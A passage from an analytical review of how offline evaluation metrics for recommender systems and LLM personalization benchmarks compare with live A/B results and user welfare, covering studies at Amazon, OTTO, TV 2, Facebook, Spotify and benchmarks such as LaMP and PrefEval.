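| Nurse's sessions, as a share of her best | 1 | 0 |
| Colleague's sessions, as a share of her best | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Average share (nDCG)** | **0.7** | **0.5** |

An A/B test that counts sessions would rank yoga higher, but the normalized score ranks strength training higher because it gives the nurse's one session as much weight as her colleague's 2.5. If both women had the same best possible score, normalizing would divide every score by the same number and could not change the order. That may be why it did no visible harm at Amazon, where a search presumably rarely leads to more than one purchase.

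When Jeunen and colleagues trained 192 recommenders on a public set of film ratings, DCG and nDCG ranked roughly a quarter of all pairs in opposite orders.

They also set out the conditions under which DCG, corrected for what users had a chance to see, equals the live reward on average. The old system must have shown every option some of the time, which is a usual requirement. The chance that a user sees an item must depend only on its position in the list. The user's reaction to it must not depend on the other items in the list or on what the system showed in other sessions. Real platforms break all of these conditions to some degree.

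Jeunen and colleagues then compared both scores with live results on a short-video platform, using a week of data from more than 40 million users. For explicit reactions such as likes in the main feed, the new system's corrected DCG had a correlation of 0.91 with the live results, and its nDCG had a correlation of −0.80. These correlations compare one system's results on different days, so they show whether a score rises and falls with the daily results, not whether it ranks different systems correctly.

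The new system was compared with the old one over five days and on four kinds of reaction, which gave 20 cases. The new system won with live users in all 20, and DCG and nDCG both scored it higher every time, although DCG detected the differences with more confidence. A metric that always scored the newer system higher would have been right just as often, so the mathematical case against normalizing DCG is stronger than the live evidence.

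Whether normalizing is a mistake also depends on what the developer wants to know. She should count sessions if she wants to forecast their total, but to learn how well the app serves a typical user, she may prefer a score in which the nurse counts as much as her colleague. When a few extreme cases dominate the total, Jeunen and colleagues recommend choosing a better live metric first and then deriving an offline score from it.

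### Working back from sales at OTTO

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, looked for offline metrics that predicted live outcomes. At OTTO, an online shop, they trained one recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They gave each of five random groups of users a different setting and recorded about 26.5 million impressions over two weeks in 2024.

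Recall at 20, measured on stored clicks, closely predicted the live click rate. A 1% increase in recall went with a 0.9% increase in clicks. Wilm and Normann devised "order density" to predict the share of live clicks that led to an order. It is the share of clicked items in the recommender's top 20 that users went on to order. A 1% increase in order density went with a 1.3% increase in the share of live clicks that led to an order, though this estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 2.2%). The product of recall and order density predicted the number of units sold.

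The large number of impressions makes the live averages fairly precise, but the study has only five different offline scores, all from varying one setting. Moving that setting towards clicks raised recall, lowered order density and increased sales. Almost any quantity that changed steadily with the setting would have passed the same test, so recall alone might have predicted sales as well as the product of recall and order density did. This hardly matters if OTTO only wants to choose a value for the setting, but the experiment does not show that the product of the two metrics would correctly rank a new kind of recommender.

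### A streaming test with two winners

*Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild* (Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared two models for choosing what the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 suggests when a film or series ends. The matrix-factorization model that TV 2 already used reflects a member's overall taste, while the sequential model also gives weight to the title just watched.

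The offline metric was mean reciprocal rank. With three suggestions, a model scores 1 if the first is what the member watched next, 1/2 if the second is, 1/3 if the third is, and 0 otherwise. The metric is the average of these scores. The sequential model scored 0.202, about 40 times the older model's 0.005.

Over ten days of data from the live test, the older model got more clicks. Members clicked 1.73% of the times it made suggestions, compared with 1.65% for the sequential model. But 26.7% of clicks on the sequential model's suggestions led to someone watching at least half the video, compared with 24.2% for the older model. The offline test had therefore pointed to the wrong model for clicks but the right one for viewing after a click, which was closer to TV 2's actual goal.

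Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that the older model's recommendations made people curious but often turned out to be less relevant once opened. They cite an earlier test of mobile game recommendations, in which the algorithms that led people to download free demos were not the ones that sold the most games.

The viewing rates leave out everyone who did not click, so they slightly exaggerate the sequential model's advantage. Multiplying them by the click rates gives about 440 half-watched videos per 100,000 impressions for the sequential model and 419 for the older one. With roughly 400,000 and 450,000 impressions in the live test's two groups, that difference is about 1.5 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

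The sequential model's advantage was nowhere near 40-fold on any live measure. The offline test scored each model on how well it predicted what members had watched next, and 25 titles accounted for more than half of all viewing time. The sequential model tends to recommend popular titles, so part of its offline score came from videos that many people would have found without it.

### When offline scores predict live results

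| Comparison | Systems run live | Offline measure | Live measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcin and colleagues | News recommenders | Accuracy on stored data | Click rate | Offline favourite came last |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Old and new versions of models | Model performance | Business metrics | Correlation of −0.1 |
| Peska and Vojtas | 12 recommenders | Ranking metrics | Click rate | Positive for new visitors, negative for the most experienced |
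| Gruson and colleagues | 12 recommenders | Estimated streaming rate | Streaming rate | Tau from 0.33 to 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues | 114 pairs of rankers | nDCG on purchases | Units bought | 94% of pairs |
| Jeunen and colleagues | Old and new system | DCG and nDCG | Likes, completed videos and similar | Right direction in 20 of 20 cases |
| Wilm and Normann | Five settings of one model | Recall times order density | Units sold | Significant positive relation |
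| Klimashevskaia and colleagues | Two models | Mean reciprocal rank | Clicks; viewing after a click | Wrong on clicks, right on viewing |

Offline scores best predicted live results when both tests counted the same action. Amazon counted purchases in both, and Spotify counted 30-second streams. At the news site and TV 2, the offline tests counted whatever people went on to read or watch, including things they would have found without recommendations, while the live tests measured how people responded to recommendations.

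Offline tests also seem to predict live results better when the systems are similar, because the log then contains reactions to most of what the new system would recommend. OTTO's test is the extreme case, since it compared five settings of one model. But when systems are very similar, their results are too close for either kind of test to tell which is better, as with Amazon's last 13 pairs. Similar systems can also differ in ways that offline metrics miss. The travel agency's best and worst recommenders were closely related, but they differed in a setting that its ranking metrics did not capture.

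The evidence for correcting the logs is more mixed than the theory suggests. On the short-video platform, correcting for position raised one correlation with live results from 0.10 to 0.85, but the data covered too few days to be conclusive. At Spotify, the wrong cap removed much of the benefit, and at Amazon, the position-corrected labels did worse than plain purchases. A team that corrects its logs should therefore check the corrected scores against past A/B tests before relying on them.

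We can't infer from these studies how often offline tests fail. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite seven earlier papers in which offline results didn't match those from real users and three in which they did, but surprising mismatches may be easier to publish than agreement. Published results can also be biased toward agreement, since a company that has developed an evaluation method has reason to report the cases where it worked. And because companies seldom run live tests of systems that scored poorly offline, they rarely discover the good ones they rejected because of a misleading benchmark.

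Nearly all the live metrics are also commercial, and none of the studies asked users whether they were better off. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt make the best case for treating a commercial metric as evidence of benefit. Netflix members pay monthly and can easily cancel, so the company's revenue should roughly follow the value they get from it. But if half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention. Its tests have found increases in viewing more often than measurable changes in retention.

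## Long experiments and surveys: when more use is not more benefit

A company that treats more clicks, streams or viewing time as evidence of more benefit is assuming that what people do shows what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that assuming more use means more benefit can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. It compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

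Their model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the model counts only that self's benefit as the user's welfare.

Suppose the nurse comes home from a night shift and opens the fitness app to watch short clips about running technique. Four quantities determine what happens:

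- v is the average value of a clip to her while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead, such as sleeping.
- q is the probability, after each clip, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that a clip hooks her impulsive self, so that the next one starts without any decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

She stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) clips and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can't until a clip fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each costs her W. Therefore:

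- Expected clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, making the clips more moreish has these effects:

| p | Clips watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave her 4 points worse off, so her reflective self never opens the app. The company would see her sessions get longer until she suddenly quit. Her sessions are longest when p is 5/6, where her benefit reaches zero.

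The company could also have reached 14 clips by making them interesting for longer. With p at 0 and q at about 0.93, she would watch 14 clips and get a benefit of 7. An A/B test that measures session length can't distinguish this change from the one that leaves her with a benefit of 1.

Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping clips may also be better. If v rises by 0.4p in the example, her benefit peaks at 6 when p is 0.5 and she watches 11 clips. Up to that point, longer sessions mean more benefit. If the company keeps raising p, it can stretch her sessions to almost 19 clips, but by then her benefit is gone.

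In this model, return visits are better evidence of benefit than session length because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But they show only that the benefit is above zero, since the nurse would open the app just as reliably for a benefit of 1 as for 5. The model also assumes that she can predict how a visit will turn out, and it leaves out cravings created by past use. A wrong prediction or a craving could bring people back to something that makes them worse off.

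### Separating what users learn from how they first react

Showing more ads on a page immediately increases ad clicks, but people who keep seeing poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google measured this slow effect in its search results. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough, because the immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the site, and even small variations can hide the learning.

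They solved this by changing the experiment's design. Suppose Google shows extra ads to one group for three months and the usual number to another, then shows both the usual number. The pages are now identical, so any remaining difference in how readily the groups click must come from what they saw earlier.

This design gives no results until the three months are over, so Google added a third group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally saw the usual number of ads. On any given day, this group and the long-exposed group both saw the extra ads, but only the long-exposed group had been seeing them for weeks. The difference between their click rates showed how much the long-exposed group had learned so far. Across ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing.

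Google halved the number of ads on its mobile pages over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. In a short A/B test, more ads might well have looked better.

Time spent may be a less sensitive measure than willingness to click. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on the platform. They conclude that users care little about the number of ads, but people may dislike the ads and stay anyway.

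Notifications raise a similar problem. Instagram used a model that predicted clicks to decide who should get a daily digest, and the click rate rose. Meta (2022) noticed that many of these digests went to very active users, who would often have seen the same stories anyway. Sending them fewer digests seemed better, but some of these users might be active because of the notifications. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a later system sent fewer notifications and got a higher click rate. The result is encouraging, but dropping the notifications people are least likely to click would raise the click rate even if no one benefited.

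### Early results that reversed

To see slow effects, a company can keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older or different version for months. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and use a holdout to measure the tests' cumulative effect.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which the early result reversed. It reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, and adds public evidence, some of it from leaked documents.

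In the first case, Facebook switched off several of its penalties on low-quality posts for a random group of users. The penalties on clickbait and on sites that exist mainly to carry ads mattered most. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

YouTube did the opposite and lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded the holdout's. Cunningham and colleagues say launch decisions typically rest on tests of one or two weeks, which would probably have favoured the wrong version in both cases. However, both results come from brief accounts in books, and we can't tell from them how often such reversals happen.

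An early result can reverse even if no individual user changes, because the mix of users who stay can change. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model. In one example, a site has well-served users, who watch 75% of what it recommends, and badly served users, who watch 25%. Well-served users stay longer, so they make up three-quarters of the audience, and the average is 62.5%. A new algorithm changes the two rates to about 70% and 44%. An A/B test at first shows an average of 63.7%, an apparent improvement. But well-served users now leave a little sooner and badly served ones stay longer, so the average eventually settles at 61.1% and the site has about 3.5% fewer users.

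Ma treats this as a failure because the site ends up smaller. The outcome for users is more ambiguous, since those who had been badly served get much better recommendations, and the average falls partly because more of them stay.

### When the recommender learns too

A personalized system learns about its users while they learn about it, which breaks the assumption in Google's design that two groups who see the same version differ only in what they have learned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. For a random group of users, the platform promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities encouraged them to get some rest. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

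Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. It had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had never learned that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity videos.

They regard the result as a better match between people and content, although it defeated the purpose of the campaign. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the celebrity videos may have raised v, the value of each item, or p, its power to keep people watching. Either would increase use, so we can't tell from the viewing figures whether the platform discovered a neglected interest or a weakness in its viewers.

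### More podcasts, less variety

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed a two-week trial in 2019 with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. About half saw ten podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country. The others saw ten that a neural network picked for them, based mainly on their music listening.

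The personalized group streamed 28.9% more podcasts, from a low base of about one stream for every 13 people. The increase came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everything belongs to one category and rises as listening spreads more evenly over more categories. An even split between comedy and news, for example, gives 0.69. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group, but listeners in that group differed more from one another.

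Personalization had changed who listened, so the listeners in the two groups weren't directly comparable. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and found that variety fell for them too. But if we include everyone and count non-listeners as having zero variety, personalization raised average variety, measured by entropy, by 21%. Whether personalization narrowed people's listening therefore depends on whether they would otherwise have listened more broadly or not at all.

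It is also unclear whether the users whose listening was narrower lost anything. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier study of Spotify in which people with more varied habits were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers, but they acknowledge that the variety may not be the cause. The trial's effects faded quickly after it ended, and the recommendations disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed a podcast. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effects of years of personalized recommendations.

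### Asking people what they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets from the personalized feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

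Readers wanted to see tweets from the personalized feed only slightly more than recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones (by 0.18). Tweets from the personalized feed made readers angrier (by 0.27) but also a little happier (by 0.12).

The effect on use was much larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. The extra tweets the other users saw may have been worth the time. Someone who reads more tweets of equal value gets more value in total, as long as each is worth more than what they would otherwise have been doing. Ratings of individual tweets don't measure the value of that alternative, which is W in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

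Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side as the engagement feed. The test was limited because the pool of tweets was small and half of them had been selected for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that users wanted to see.

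### Stated preferences are proxies too

Survey answers depend on the question. Several participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger others. Most ratings on a five-point scale are 4 or 5, which may be why YouTube once used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three positive options in between.

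A platform can also pick the survey question that gives the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

Most users never answer a survey, so platforms train models to predict how they would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A feed that ranks posts by these predictions is therefore using a weak proxy for survey answers, which are themselves a proxy for benefit to the user.

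Behaviour can be just as easy to influence. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure measures how many people really want like counts hidden.

Surveys can still improve a feed without driving people away. Several platforms said at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. In one Facebook test, a model that predicted dislikes increased a measure of whether posts were "worth your time" by 3.3% and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8–10%. When Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, a holdout test found that 0.5% more people reported the highest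 level of satisfaction.

### Feeds that changed use but not attitudes

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of the usual ones. Over the following three months, average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

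This is good evidence that engagement ranking does not polarize users within a few months, at least not in a way that switching it off would undo. It is weaker evidence about users' welfare, because political attitudes are a poor measure of how someone's life is going. The chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook, probably because it dropped the platform's quality filters along with its engagement predictions.

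The effect of adding a feature also can't necessarily be inferred from the effect of removing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12. People who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Meta's experiment only took the algorithm away, so it could have missed such an effect. Neither switch on X had a significant effect on well-being.

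The largest recent independent trial ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rearrange Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people. Besides a control group, there were five experimental feeds. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, for example, and another added news from credible sources. Pooled across the five, the results were:

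| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Polarization | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of users' reported experience | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

A company that measured only time on X would have judged the new feeds a success, even though users reported a slightly worse experience. Most of that decline came from two feeds, one that added news and one that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and unwelcome views are unpleasant to read, and that these feeds may have displaced posts people valued. The news feed was also one of two feeds that significantly reduced polarization. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but people scroll mostly on phones, so changing the whole feed could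 have larger effects.

### Trials that measured well-being

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up social media and ended up no less happy, and in some cases happier. The results suggest that heavy use can add little to welfare. But the experiments compare using a service with not using it, whereas a developer needs to know which of two versions is better for people.

Comparisons between versions of a platform have mostly found no effect on well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, including some from whom it had withheld recent ranking changes for six months, and found no difference in well-being between the groups. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than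 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. Fewer are needed if the analysis also uses people's earlier answers. Stray and colleagues detected effects of 0.027 and 0.038 on other survey measures, so they would probably have detected an effect of 0.05 on well-being. Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that size, because their margins of error on other outcomes were around 0.1 for people who switched to the algorithm. Facebook's survey could have detected an effect much smaller than 0.05, unless very few of the 100,000 were in the holdout.

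All these trials also change the feed for a few users while leaving the rest of the platform as it was. If everyone's feed changed, writers and video makers would adapt, and users would see different material. A trial that randomizes individual users can't measure that effect.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% average change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Most people can watch diet videos without harm, but a feed full of them could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and that harm would barely change the average in a well-being survey.

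## What personalization benchmarks for language models score

Logs don't record how a user would react to an assistant's new answer, so a benchmark needs another way to judge whether the answer is right. Some benchmarks count an answer as right if it matches what a real user once wrote. Others check it against a preference that researchers wrote into an invented user's history, grade an agent's actions with a rubric, or use ratings from the people who asked the questions.

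*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) examined how 31 personalization papers at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, tested their systems. All 31 used offline evaluation, and some used more than one method. Fourteen compared a model's output with a real user's, 18 used synthetic users, and 17 used LLM judges. Ten of the 17 papers that used LLM judges checked whether their judge was reliable. Only two papers ran studies with end users.

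### Matching what a user wrote

*LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, set the pattern for comparing a model's output with a real user's. The benchmark has seven tasks. In three, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher cited, which of 15 tags someone gave a film, or how many stars a reviewer gave a product. In the other four, it writes a news headline, the title of a research paper, an email subject line or a tweet.

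Suppose the nurse's emails were part of the subject-line task. The model receives an email in which she asks a colleague to swap shifts, along with some of her earlier emails and their subject lines. It writes a new subject line, and the benchmark compares this with the one she actually used, "quick question about thursday". The comparison uses ROUGE-1, which in its usual form is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Two invented answers would score as follows:

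| Model's subject line | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| quick question about friday | 3 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Can you take my Thursday night shift? | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |

The first line has the wrong day, and the second tells the colleague what she wants. Salemi and colleagues also use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. It gives the same two scores here.

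A line scores 1 only if it contains exactly the words the nurse used. Every departure from her wording lowers the score, so the second line would score below 1 even if she liked it better than her own. Balepur and colleagues object that this kind of test "assumes LLMs cannot create outputs better than users".

That objection matters most when people want help with their writing. If the nurse wants emails that her colleagues will think she wrote, her own text is a sensible target. In the star-rating task, the reviewer's own rating is the right target, because only the reviewer can say how many stars the product deserved. Salemi and colleagues concede that this task is somewhat artificial, since real reviews usually come with a rating. In the headline task, the "user" is the journalist, so the score depends on how closely the model imitates the journalist and not on whether readers found the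 headline useful.

Adding items from the user's history raised scores by an average of 12.2% for models with no extra training, although it slightly lowered them on tweets. FlanT5-XXL, an open model, scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three writing tasks on which both were tested. Salemi and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-3.5 was worse, because the results depend heavily on the prompt. They also acknowledge that the usual metrics for generated text "do not incorporate the user into their evaluation process". Two 2026 papers, *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* and *Less Is Personal*, still report scores on one of these metrics, ROUGE, for LaMP's public writing tasks.

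*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Its stated goal is to generate text as similar as possible to what the user wrote. In the review task, the model gets the product description, the user's rating and a detailed summary of the user's experience. Since this input already includes the user's opinion, the task is mostly to express it the way the user would.

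Kumar and colleagues added a third metric, METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms, and the choice of metric sometimes changed the result. When writing abstracts without personalization, GPT-3.5 scored higher than LLaMA-2 on ROUGE-1 (0.39 to 0.35) but lower on METEOR (0.25 to 0.29). For Reddit posts, personalizing GPT-3.5 raised its ROUGE-1 and METEOR scores but lowered its ROUGE-L score. A later benchmark, *LaMP-QA*, evaluates long answers to users' questions and compares several scoring methods with human preferences.

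### An experiment with 50 bloggers

Even a benchmark meant to measure imitation may fail to measure it. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, compared three ways of measuring whether a model writes like a particular person.

Sawant chose 50 bloggers and five posts by each, and had a model reduce every post to a neutral summary of its content. The language model Qwen 3 32B then wrote a new post from each summary in four ways. It received no information about the author, or five of the author's posts, or a style profile that it had extracted from the author's posts, or the author's posts alongside contrasting ones by other people and some statistics on style. This produced 1,000 texts, which Sawant scored on three metrics:

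- LUAR is a neural network trained to tell authors apart. It measures how similar the new texts are to the blogger's own.
- For the trait score, an LLM judge reads ten of the blogger's posts and writes five yes-or-no questions about their style. The score is the share of these traits that the new text shows.
- The function-word score compares how often two texts use 60 common words such as "the" and "of".

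Sawant also scored real posts by the same blogger and by different bloggers, to show what good and bad scores look like.

| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR | Traits | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 0.742 |
| Posts by different bloggers | 0.626 | 0.390 | 0.695 |
| Model without personalization | 0.484 | 0.384 | 0.741 |
| Model with five sample posts | 0.508 | 0.433 | 0.749 |
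| Model with a style profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 0.761 |
| Model with contrasting authors | 0.494 | 0.447 | 0.752 |

All four methods failed on LUAR, which rated a randomly chosen human blogger's writing as more similar to the target blogger's than any of the imitations. On the trait score, the style profile clearly did best, scoring higher than even the target blogger's own posts. On function words, the model scored as well as the target blogger without being given any information about them. Across the 1,000 texts, the three metrics were nearly uncorrelated, with pairwise correlations of 0.013, 0.026 and 0.067.

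The style profile probably scored highest on traits because it resembles the questions the judge used for grading. A language model makes the profile by listing the notable features of an author's posts, and the judge writes its questions in much the same way. The questions were also unstable, since only about two of the five recurred when the judge wrote a new set for the same blogger.

If all three metrics measured resemblance to the author, a text that scored well on one should tend to score well on the others. Cronbach and Meehl required the same of psychological tests meant to measure one construct. The correlations here are so low that at least two of the three metrics must be measuring something else, or measuring resemblance too noisily to be useful. The experiment may exaggerate the disagreement a little, because one model wrote all 1,000 texts and they differ less from one another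 than texts by different people would. Still, a researcher who used only the trait score would have picked a winner whose scores on the other two metrics barely differ from the rest.

LUAR has the best evidence that it measures authorship. Given five posts at a time, it rated a pair by the same blogger above a pair by different bloggers 96% of the time. But those were all human posts, and LUAR was trained on human writing from Reddit, so it may give machine text low scores because the text looks unfamiliar. Sawant replies that LUAR was also 92% accurate on the same kind of comparison between generated texts, where it had to tell which blogger a text was imitating. LUAR must therefore detect more than whether a machine wrote the text, though some of its accuracy may come from subject matter, since bloggers return to the same topics. The result doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.5 and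 0.626 is due to machine origin alone. Nobody asked readers whether the imitations sounded like the bloggers.

The result also covers only prompt-based methods on two mid-sized open models. Training a model on each author's writing might do better.

Sawant's *PersonalBench* (2026), a longer account of the experiment, shows how much the content of a prompt can affect the results. When the prompt contained the first sentence of the real post instead of a neutral summary, the judge rated 50% of the unpersonalized texts as possibly by the blogger, up from 22%, because the model had picked up the blogger's voice from that sentence. Adding five sample posts seemed to make the imitation worse on traits with that prompt, but made it better with the neutral summary.

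### Respecting a planted preference

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested whether assistants act on something the user has told them. Their benchmark, PrefEval, contains 1,000 pairs, each a preference and a later question, and expresses each preference in three ways. In one item, the user mentions avoiding seafood because of an allergy. After unrelated conversation taken from real chats with other assistants, the user asks which Japanese dishes to try on a trip.

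Zhao and colleagues wrote each question so that a generic answer, such as a list of Japanese dishes here, would probably violate the preference. An LLM judge checks whether the answer violates the preference, whether it acknowledges that preference, whether it invents a different one, and whether it is helpful. In a quicker version, the model picks from four options, only one of which respects the preference.

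On questions about restaurants, GPT-4o followed the user's preference 7% of the time after ten turns of unrelated conversation. Adding a sentence reminding it to consider the user's preferences raised this to 98%, so the model could evidently find the preference but did not use it without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder raised accuracy only from 5% to 23%, so by then the model was probably also failing to find the preference. These models are old now, but the comparison shows how a benchmark can help identify why a model fails as well as detect that it does.

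*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 20 invented people whose preferences change. GPT-4o wrote each person's life events and up to 60 sessions of conversation with an assistant. In one item, a user who loves Italian food later says that she prefers Mediterranean cooking, then mentions having been to an Italian restaurant. In the correct reply, one of four options, the assistant remarks that she now prefers Mediterranean food. Wrong answers rely on outdated or irrelevant facts. The best models got about 52% right overall, against 25% for guessing. They scored 60–70% on recalling facts and tracking changes but 30–50% on using the user's latest situation in a reply.

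The lower scores are harder to interpret because the right answer is more debatable. In another question from this benchmark, PersonaMem, a user who likes Mediterranean seafood asks how to make impactful lifestyle changes, and the official answer suggests a Mediterranean diet. A real person might have been thinking about sleep or money. Three annotators checked 90 of the questions and judged the official answer best 90% of the time, but they could judge only whether it suited the description of the user, because there was no real user to ask.

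*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues) applies the same idea to assistants that carry out tasks, using a varied set of user profiles. As in the other benchmarks, an assistant scores well by following the wishes recorded in the user's profile. This is reasonable to measure, but it can reward assistants for using the profile too much. An assistant that mentioned the nurse's knee injury in every reply, even one about lasagne, would get a perfect score on a benchmark in which every question depends on the injury.

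### Knowing when to leave the profile out

Newer benchmarks include questions that the assistant should answer without using the profile. *OP-Bench* (2026) has questions about topics outside the user's stored preferences and about topics that only look related to them. An LLM scores whether the assistant avoided unnecessary personalization, a test the lasagne reply would fail.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) allows an assistant to mention or accommodate a remembered preference, but not to let it control a part of the decision outside its proper scope. The nurse's preference for short workouts, for example, could shape her training plan but should not decide whether she sees a doctor about her knee. The rubric also describes the opposite fault, discarding a preference that was still useful.

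*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of test and bases its users on real activity instead of inventing them entirely. It starts with a Meta dataset of synthetic users, drawn from the pooled social-media records of groups of about ten similar people. GPT-5.5 uses 200 of these users and more than a million recorded actions to infer preferences and write a personality, a writing style and a digital life across six services for each user. Among other things, the benchmark tests whether an assistant avoids personalizing when doing so would be repetitive, outdated or inappropriate. Adding a memory module increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others.

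Only about 5% of the actions in the real records are explicit signals such as likes. The rest are implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. Jiang and colleagues require repeated evidence before they accept a preference, and they count an explicit action twice as much as an implicit one. Repetition guards against accidents, such as a phone left open on a video, but impulsive behavior can also repeat. An assistant can therefore still score as correct on this kind of benchmark for serving the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

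### Marking what an agent does

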